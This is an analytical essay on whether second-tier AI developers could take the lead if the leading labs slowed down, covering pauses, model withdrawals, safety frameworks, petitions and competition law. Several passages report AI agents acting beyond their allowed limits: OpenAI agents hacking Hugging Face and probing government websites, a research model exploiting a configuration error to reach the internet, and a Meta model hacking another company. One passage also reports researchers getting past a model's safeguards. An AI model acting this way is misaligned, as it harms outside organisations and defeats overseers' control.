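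Meta's later record is more convincing. Between Llama 4 and Muse Wonder, Meta changed its researchers, its methods and the size of its models but kept largely the same social networks, so posts and videos can't have been what it was missing.

### The case for data from agents at work

FutureSearch mostly ranked companies by their access to what people had already written, filmed or emailed. One reply is that such data mattered most when pretraining on text drove progress, and that models now improve more by learning from agents at work. A web page usually shows only a finished program or report, whereas an agent's record includes the failed attempts and corrections as well as the result. On this view, a lab with millions of programmers using its agent could have plenty of useful data without owning a social network. FutureSearch did credit OpenAI with "highly relevant data" from ChatGPT,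 but it doubted that Anthropic was ahead even on code.

Training on data from Microsoft employees led programmers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions in GitHub's tests, The Decoder reports. This supports the reply to some extent because, like Cursor's results, it shows that usage data can improve a coding product.

Grok 4.6 comes closer to testing whether data from a product like Cursor improves general capability. According to SpacexAI's summary, xAI trained Grok 4.5 further instead of pretraining a new base model, and the added data included Cursor's records. Grok's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 2.3 points in five weeks, about as much as the frontier gains in two months. But xAI had already trained Grok 4.5 on some Cursor data, it made other changes at the same time as it added the new data, and the margin of error is almost as large as the gain.

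Cursor's Composer 2.5 shows how far a specialised company can get without building a base model. Cursor took the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining on a large collection of code and then used reinforcement learning. The resulting model ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But the reinforcement learning used a simulated version of Cursor's software, so good artificial tasks may have mattered more than customers' records.

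A lab can also pay people to produce data about work. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) describes hiring experienced professionals to create examples of their tasks. In a lawsuit against a California law on disclosing training data, xAI argued that if OpenAI discovered an important dataset xAI was using, it would "almost certainly acquire" it too (PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*). xAI had a reason to argue this because it wanted to keep its sources secret, but the point is plausible for any data that is for sale. Records from a company's own product are harder for a competitor to buy.

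### Users during a slowdown

During a slowdown, records of how customers use its agents would be especially valuable to a follower, because it could grade the agents' work by whether customers kept, corrected or discarded it, without needing a stronger model. This could partly replace what the follower had been learning from Claude or GPT. It would work less well for the hardest research, which few customers attempt and fewer can judge.

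xAI and Microsoft are in the best position to benefit, since programming is close to AI research and both own tools that programmers use every day. Muse's shopping trips and travel bookings could teach Meta's models to complete long tasks reliably, but they involve little of the reasoning needed to design a better model. Meta would learn more from its new coding agent, Muse Code, if enough programmers chose it.

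If the leading labs kept selling their existing models, most of their customers would have little reason to leave, and rivals would gain users slowly. If the labs withdrew the models, hundreds of millions of people would suddenly need a replacement. Meta could reach many of them immediately through its messaging apps, and Microsoft could do so through its office software.

Those new users would bring data, but serving them would require chips. According to Сизов, Zuckerberg said that Muse would need a great deal of computing power in the near term and that Meta was building enough capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. A company that took in the leading labs' customers all at once might have to delay its next training run to serve them.

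## What happened when leading labs were held back

The three leading labs have never slowed down together, so nobody has seen how the second-tier developers would respond. But each of them had a setback in 2026. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, OpenAI paused some of its training over the summer, and Google fell behind without choosing to. Meta and xAI both passed Google for a time, but neither took first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

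### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 immediately ranked first, nearly five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model from any other lab, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

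Three days later, Anthropic received the order to cut off every foreign national from both models. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. All its other models stayed on sale, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a second-tier developer. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable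 5 went back on sale the next day, after 19 days off the market.

Anthropic probably kept first place even without Fable 5. Its models had held the top two positions on 9 June, so the withdrawal left another Claude model, almost certainly Claude Opus 4.8, ahead of GPT-5.5. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Both labs faced restrictions on their newest models at around the same time, but their older models still outranked Grok 4.3 and Muse Spark, the best that xAI and Meta had on sale. A follower would have taken first place by default only if the leading labs had withdrawn their older models too.

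xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 the day after, but neither was a response to the withdrawal. Musk had disclosed Grok 4.5's base model in May, and Meta was making regular updates to Muse Spark. Microsoft had announced its new MAI models on 2 June, before the order. At Amazon, DeSantis was admitting that month that the company's models weren't at the frontier.

The withdrawal affected the use of two models much more than the development of new ones. The order didn't require Anthropic to stop training, and by early August the company had released Claude Opus 5, which scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on the index. Some research may have slowed, because the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

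The episode was also a poor test of how much followers depend on the leaders' models. Meta and xAI lost access to Fable 5 after only three days, but they could still have bought answers from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also had safeguards against some requests related to distillation, so it may not have been much use for training other models anyway.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in July, after its agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tight restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The main pause was already over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August.

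A separate restriction followed on 7 August. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI's own rules required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

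| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Shuts down a training service, then restores it with restrictions | |
| 5 August | Discusses the Hugging Face attack at a security conference | Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 |
| 7 August | Announces that it is slowing Astra | |
| 12 August | | xAI releases Grok 4.6 |
| 18 August | Says that its two-week pause is over but its largest run is still on hold | |
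| 2 September | | Meta releases Muse Spark 1.3 |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations | |
| 21 September | | xAI releases Grok 4.7 |
| 25 September | Announces a second pause | |
| 1 October | Resumes training its most advanced models | |
| 12 October | | Meta releases Muse Wonder |

On 18 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of work on Astra. It continued smaller training runs and tests, other research, and work on products for customers, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

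Astra came out 16 days after that announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), but on 4 September Artificial Analysis ranked it second, behind Claude Fable 5.1. For the model customers were waiting for, the slowdown therefore lasted at most 45 days, from the July shutdown to Astra's release. The largest planned run may have been delayed longer.

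The August restriction stopped little of OpenAI's research, according to the company's own figures. OpenAI reported in September that in the week after 7 August, the number of chips it assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that the other models had been using almost three times as many chips as the Astra-class models (0.85 × 59.2 ÷ 17.2 ≈ 2.9). Total chip use in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed therefore fell by only about 2%, a much smaller drop than the July shutdown had caused.

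If a pause stops a lab from training one model, the lab can easily use the same chips to train another. A pause that covers a single model may therefore hardly slow the lab, and may even help its other projects.

The new safeguards could slow OpenAI for longer than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. If that applied to all of its reinforcement learning and it had no spare chips, the company could do about 83% as much as before (1 ÷ 1.2). Over a year, it would lose as much reinforcement learning as in a two-month pause. The real loss is probably smaller, because some of the compute is used to update the models' parameters, which doesn't require monitoring.

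### Did the followers gain from OpenAI's slowdown?

Anthropic held first place before, during and after OpenAI's slowdown, with Claude Fable 5, then Claude Opus 5 and then Claude Fable 5.1. It didn't join the pause. On 14 August it said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Meta or xAI would have had to overtake Anthropic as well as OpenAI to lead.

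xAI did catch up with OpenAI for a while. On 12 August Grok 4.6 drew level on the index with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then OpenAI's best public model. But Astra already existed, and OpenAI released it 22 days later. A spokesperson said the company had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. If the delay was longer than about three weeks, OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra before Grok 4.6 came out, and xAI would not have drawn level.

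xAI and Meta would almost certainly have released their August models even if OpenAI had never paused. OpenAI's staff first spoke publicly about slowing their research in the first week of August, too late for the other companies to plan those releases around it. Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 that same week, and xAI released Grok 4.6 about a week later, which isn't long enough to train and test a model. Axios reported in August that Meta had also released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop.

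The later models are harder to judge. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, so both companies could have sped up or extended their final training after hearing about OpenAI's pause. Neither company is known to have done so. Microsoft and Amazon released no new flagship models during the slowdown.

Executives' statements were a poor guide to what their companies would do in the short term. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace on 12 September (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026), while Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Yet xAI and Meta both released new flagship models within a month.

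OpenAI's second pause was even shorter. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company said on 25 September it had stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different cause, a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement. Claude Opus 5.5 had taken first place on 22 September, and no second-tier developer displaced it during the pause. Meta released Muse Wonder 11 days after training resumed, but a model that size must have been in training for much longer.

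Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thought OpenAI's summer pause would change little. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), he argued that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause". The record supports his view on competition, since a stronger lab stayed ahead throughout the few weeks when OpenAI stopped part of its work.

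The pause may have helped OpenAI keep some of its researchers. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, a longer slowdown would persuade some people to stay at the leading labs, even if it drove others to Meta or xAI.

### Google's decline and recovery

Google's decline has no exact starting date. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked above Meta's new Muse Spark, and it had the best score on Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge until Claude Fable 5 beat it in June. By August, setbacks with Gemini and the loss of senior scientists had weakened Google's position, and on 4 September Google ranked seventh, behind Meta and xAI.

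This is the only one of the three cases in which second-tier developers clearly overtook a leading lab. No one at Google had agreed to slow down, yet they stayed ahead of it for weeks. A leading lab that loses momentum can therefore expect Meta and xAI to pass it.

But Anthropic and OpenAI were still ahead, so Meta and xAI could learn from them. A lab following those two could overtake Google without being able to make advances first. If anything, Google's decline shows that leading labs can fall behind one at a time without stopping progress at the frontier, because another lab continues it.

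Google also kept working on Gemini 4, which briefly returned it to first place in late October. On 18 November it released Gemini 4 Neon, which was slightly better than October's Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

A lab that had stopped training could not have recovered so fast, because it would have had no new model like Gemini 4 to release. Meta or xAI would probably have kept its lead over such a lab for more than eight weeks. But a lab that chose to pause might not lose scientists as Google did, and it could start its next training run with months of new research. How long a follower stayed ahead would depend on what the paused lab did during the pause.

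### What a real test would require

A real test would need all three leading labs to stop training more capable models at the same time. The halt would have to cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and it would have to apply to every model, because OpenAI moved its chips to other projects when it restricted Astra.

A halt at a leading lab would have to last longer than a rival's training cycle for the rival to start and release a new model during it. xAI's training cycle is around ten weeks, but OpenAI's main pause lasted two weeks.

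Even a ten-week halt would show only that a follower could finish another model. The follower would have to catch up before it could show that it can advance the frontier, and catching up would take xAI six to 17 months by the earlier estimates.

Then someone would have to measure how fast the follower advanced once it was in front. The frontier has recently gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch index, so a follower at half that pace would gain seven. After one month, the gains at those two paces would differ by only 0.6 points. The score for Grok 4.6 has a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way, so the difference between two such scores has a margin of about 2.7 (1.9 × √2). The gap between the two paces would take four to five months to exceed that. Even on the most favourable estimate, the halt would have to last about 11 months.

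Public scores wouldn't be enough to show that a follower had taken the lead, because the leading labs would still have unreleased models. Outside evaluators would need to test those models alongside the follower's new ones and confirm that the leading labs had stopped. Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to frontier labs, with offices and company laptops, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it, ABC News reports. Evaluators could use that access to make the comparison. They would also need to record whether the follower was still buying answers or coding help from the leaders' models, since succeeding without them would be stronger evidence of the follower's own ability.

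Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining until at least January comes closer to a planned halt than anything OpenAI did. According to Lotz, Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. But the postponement affects only one stage of training at one lab, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind haven't joined it.

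## Whether the companies would go ahead and would be permitted to

Even if a second-tier developer had the chips, staff and methods to take the lead, its owners might choose to slow down too, or the government might hold back its models. Statements by the companies' leaders are a weak guide to what would happen, because several have called for caution while building as fast as they could.

### What their leaders have said and done

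Meta has made the most detailed public case for going ahead. On 28 July 2026 Zuckerberg wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). In a 6,500-word essay on 10 August, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he warned that slowing American model releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. He argued that companies copy each other's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable".

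Zuckerberg also expects that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that doesn't give them substantial compute for this will fall behind. He wants Meta to keep most of its compute for users but use enough for self-improvement to stay competitive. A company with that plan would find it hard to stop while anyone else continued.

Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worried more about a few organisations controlling the best AI than about any of the specific risks other people discuss. In the essay he wrote that the most dangerous scenario for human control was one in which leading labs trained powerful models and kept them for themselves. If those labs stopped releasing models but continued their research, he would probably see that as a reason for Meta to speed up.

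He did leave some room for delay, accepting that American labs might sometimes be far enough ahead that taking more time "may lead to safer solutions". If a self-improving system showed signs of harmful behaviour, he wrote, labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately". But he didn't define harmful behaviour or say that adjusting could mean stopping. In September he opposed a coordinated slowdown.

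Meta's behaviour fits these views. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that one of Meta's models had hacked another company days before the essay appeared. OpenAI had paused some training after a similar incident. Meta isn't known to have paused any, and it released Muse Spark 1.3 about three weeks after the essay.

Musk's record is harder to interpret. In March 2023, the month he founded xAI, he signed an open letter calling for labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, as Fortune (2023) reported. xAI's first Grok model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4, so xAI didn't strictly go against the letter, but it has trained larger and larger models ever since. In September 2026 Musk endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress, and xAI released Grok 4.7 about a week later.

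Suleyman has said Microsoft is prepared to pause or abandon development if the risks escalate. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he described systems that would mostly specialise in particular problems and work "within limits", without a high degree of autonomy. A company that kept to this would be slow to hand its research over to AI, and so less likely to overtake labs that had already started doing so. But in 2026 Suleyman switched to working on superintelligence full-time.

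Amazon's leaders have talked about AI mostly in terms of cost and customer choice. Jassy has forecast that there will be several comparable frontier models, and DeSantis hopes that Amazon's will be among the leading ones by mid-2027. Neither statement suggests that the company is planning for a slowdown.

Microsoft and Amazon have also opposed restrictions on open-weight models. In July Microsoft organised a letter defending these models, and Amazon was among the 235 companies that signed it (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation, as Zuckerberg did in his essay. Distillation helps companies that are behind learn from the leaders' models.

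### What the companies have promised

All four companies have made a general promise to stop in extreme cases. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* quoted experts who doubted that promises alone would be enough.

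Meta's published rules show how such a promise can change. Meta (2025) issued the first version in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control over AI |
| What makes a model's risk "critical" | It would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk | Developing it further could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, or releasing it would uniquely enable one |
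| Action at critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Action at high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous", and in some ways it is, since it covers more risks and a model reaches the critical level more easily. Meta still says it will continue developing a critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. But the default has changed from stopping to continuing with precautions. Meta itself decides whether the precautions are good enough, as it did when it released Muse Spark.

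The new rules would also be harder to apply if Meta took the lead. Throughout development, Meta compares each model with a "reference class" of similar ones, including other companies' models, to predict its risks and choose tests. If Meta's model were more capable than any other, there would be no close equivalent to compare it with. Among the dangers Meta lists is AI development speeding up until new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them.

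In August Zuckerberg said Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check that each model met them. This could delay a release, but he didn't say the board could stop a training run.

Microsoft has made a clearer promise. In a report for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where AI companies describe their safety practices, Microsoft wrote that if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce, it would "pause development and deployment" until it could. The risks it tracks include AI that can do expert-level AI research by itself. But Microsoft said in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) that it expected to revise its rules significantly over time.

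xAI has been slow to publish its rules. On 20 February 2025 xAI (2025) released a draft that applied only to models it hadn't yet begun developing, and promised an update within three months. xAI dated the next version 20 August, three months late. In between it launched Grok 4 without publishing the results of its safety tests, despite its Seoul promise to be open about risks, according to Fortune (2025). The August rules allowed xAI to shut down a running system temporarily in an emergency, which is different from promising not to train the next one. xAI (2026) put a newer version into effect on 30 June 2026.

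Amazon's February 2025 framework deals more with releasing models than with training them. Amazon promised not to deploy a model that exceeds the framework's risk thresholds without suitable safeguards.

Companies can change these policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from 12 companies, including all four second-tier developers, and finds that every policy includes a procedure for updating it. The leading labs have weakened promises too. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute used its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* to urge Anthropic to restore the commitment to pause that it had dropped in February.

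California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act now gives such documents some legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. xAI stated in December 2025 that its framework complied. But a company can change its framework if it publishes its reasons, and $1 million is less than 0.3% of the estimated $370 million cost of a large training run.

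### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

The July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier", signed by staff at several companies, asked Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of a pause, but they didn't call for one or ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

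akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous:

| Employer | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Microsoft | 1 |
| Amazon | 1 |
| SpaceX, including xAI | 0 |

The second-tier developers therefore supplied 64 signatures, or less than 6%. Their staff didn't necessarily care less about the risks. The petition probably spread through friends and colleagues, mostly at the leading labs. OpenAI's researchers helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so their employees had little to fear from signing. Staff at SpaceX had no such assurance, though they could have signed anonymously. Many people at Microsoft and Amazon may never have heard of the petition, or may not have thought of themselves as working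 for a "frontier AI company".

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Most employees at Microsoft and Amazon don't work on AI models, so a percentage calculated the same way for those companies would mean very little.

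Even the people who signed disagreed about slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that labs had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI without proper care could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned.

The signatories from Meta include Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist, who wrote that AI was advancing at a rate society might not be ready for, and Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk, who can under Meta's April rules demand more safeguards before a release. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" but wanted the tools ready in case they were needed. The petition appeared on the same day as Zuckerberg's article in the Wall Street Journal. If Meta went ahead during a joint slowdown, it might do so against the advice of some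 of its senior researchers.

### Government control of new models

No US law requires a company to get permission before it trains a model, but in 2026 the government gained a lot of influence over releases. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" to give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out a licensing requirement. But the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month and got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

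The government could apply the same controls to a second-tier developer. Nolan reports that officials restricted GPT-5.6 because they found it had capabilities similar to those that had led to the earlier restrictions on Anthropic. If the government judges models by what they can do, it would have the same reason to restrict a Grok or Muse model that was equally good at hacking. Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let the government test their models before release, according to gentic.news (2026).

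The releases of Grok 4.6 in August and Muse Wonder in October aren't a real test of whether the government would let a company take the lead. By August the government had allowed Fable 5 back on sale, so it had less reason to worry about models of roughly the same ability. It could respond very differently to a model well beyond the existing frontier.

Controls on releases wouldn't necessarily stop a follower from advancing the frontier. xAI's training cycle is about ten weeks. If it waited for a 30-day review before starting its next model, each cycle would take about 100 days instead of 70, and xAI would progress 30% more slowly. But it could train the next model during the review. Customers would then get each model a month later, while xAI's best unreleased model would improve as fast as before.

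An order like the one in June would do more damage, because it would also stop a developer's foreign researchers from using its best model. It would be especially awkward for a company that had already published the model's weights, as Meta and Amazon do with some models, because the company couldn't recall the copies abroad.

The government might also prefer that a follower keep going. Officials worry about losing the lead to China, so if three American labs stopped, Meta or xAI could argue that the country depended on them. Zuckerberg has proposed that labs give the government partly trained versions of new models, so that officials can prepare for the models' abilities without delaying releases.

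Stricter rules would require new policy. Axios reports that in July Google DeepMind's Hassabis proposed a federally supervised body to test models before release, with voluntary reviews that could later become binding. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. Such rules would apply to second-tier developers whether or not they wanted to slow down.

### Whether labs may agree to pause

US competition law could prevent the leading labs from agreeing to slow down. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat some kinds as illegal regardless of the reasons for them. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and an agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like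 one.

The risk depends on how the labs organise the pause. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three ways of doing this:

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
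| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one lab's failure still limits its rivals' output |
| The labs sign a formal agreement with each other | High |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, would also help a court establish that an illegal agreement existed. Labs can't rely on safety as a defence, because the Supreme Court has rejected a similar argument from engineers, who said competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. A court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company could spend years in litigation before finding out, and might have to pay triple damages.

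A lab can still pause by itself, as OpenAI did, and hope that others follow. But the leaders and a second-tier developer would have no binding promises from each other.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at certain levels of capability. Companies obeying a law aren't conspiring, so the competition problem would largely disappear. The law would also bind Meta and xAI. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have asked the public for advice on new guidelines for cooperation between competitors. Those guidelines could clarify when a pause is lawful, but they couldn't force any company to join one.

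### Whether a follower would join

The companies would have obvious commercial reasons to go ahead. If a two-month lead is as valuable as Zuckerberg says, a chance to overtake all three leading labs at once would be worth far more. Investors also expect progress. Axios reported that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to optimism about AI in the summer of 2026. Meta said in July that its AI-related investments could reach $145 billion in 2026. If the company held back, Zuckerberg would have to explain why it wasn't using its new data centres to build better models.

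The companies also have commercial reasons to join a slowdown. Training is expensive, and a company that stopped could use the same chips to serve customers. Microsoft and Amazon sell the leading labs' models, so they would still earn money from the best AI available. SpaceX would continue to collect rent from Anthropic and Google as long as those two kept serving customers.

How much a follower would gain by refusing to stop depends largely on whether the leaders would then resume. Anthropic might, since it wants others near the frontier to stop too. Suppose a follower is seven months of progress behind, counting the leaders' unreleased models, and continues at 0.8 of the normal pace. If the leaders notice after three months and start again, the follower will have gained 2.4 months but will still be 4.6 months behind. It would gain much more if the leaders stayed stopped for a year.

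A follower would also lose something by joining an agreement to stop immediately, because it would stay in fourth place or lower. Zuckerberg would be especially unlikely to accept that, given his fear of a few labs controlling the best models. Meta and xAI might be more willing to accept a limit on capability, which would let them continue until they matched the leaders' best models. By the earlier estimates, xAI would need between six and 17 months to reach that point, so a limit lasting six months would not hold it back. But the leading labs would lose their advantage, and more companies would have models with dangerous abilities.

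Experience suggests that goodwill isn't enough. Tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 letter, and no lab paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Musk's support for slowing down might mean more if the leading labs stopped first and could prove it, because nobody has yet offered him those terms.

Microsoft seems the most likely of the four to join a credible joint slowdown. It has promised to pause if it can't control a risk, and it makes a lot of money from OpenAI's existing models. Amazon has similar commercial reasons but has promised less. Musk could join or refuse. Meta is the most likely to refuse, and Zuckerberg controls the company, so neither investors nor worried researchers could easily overrule him. The fifth premise therefore probably holds for Meta if the slowdown is voluntary. It would fail if Congress or the administration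 made the same limits compulsory for everyone.
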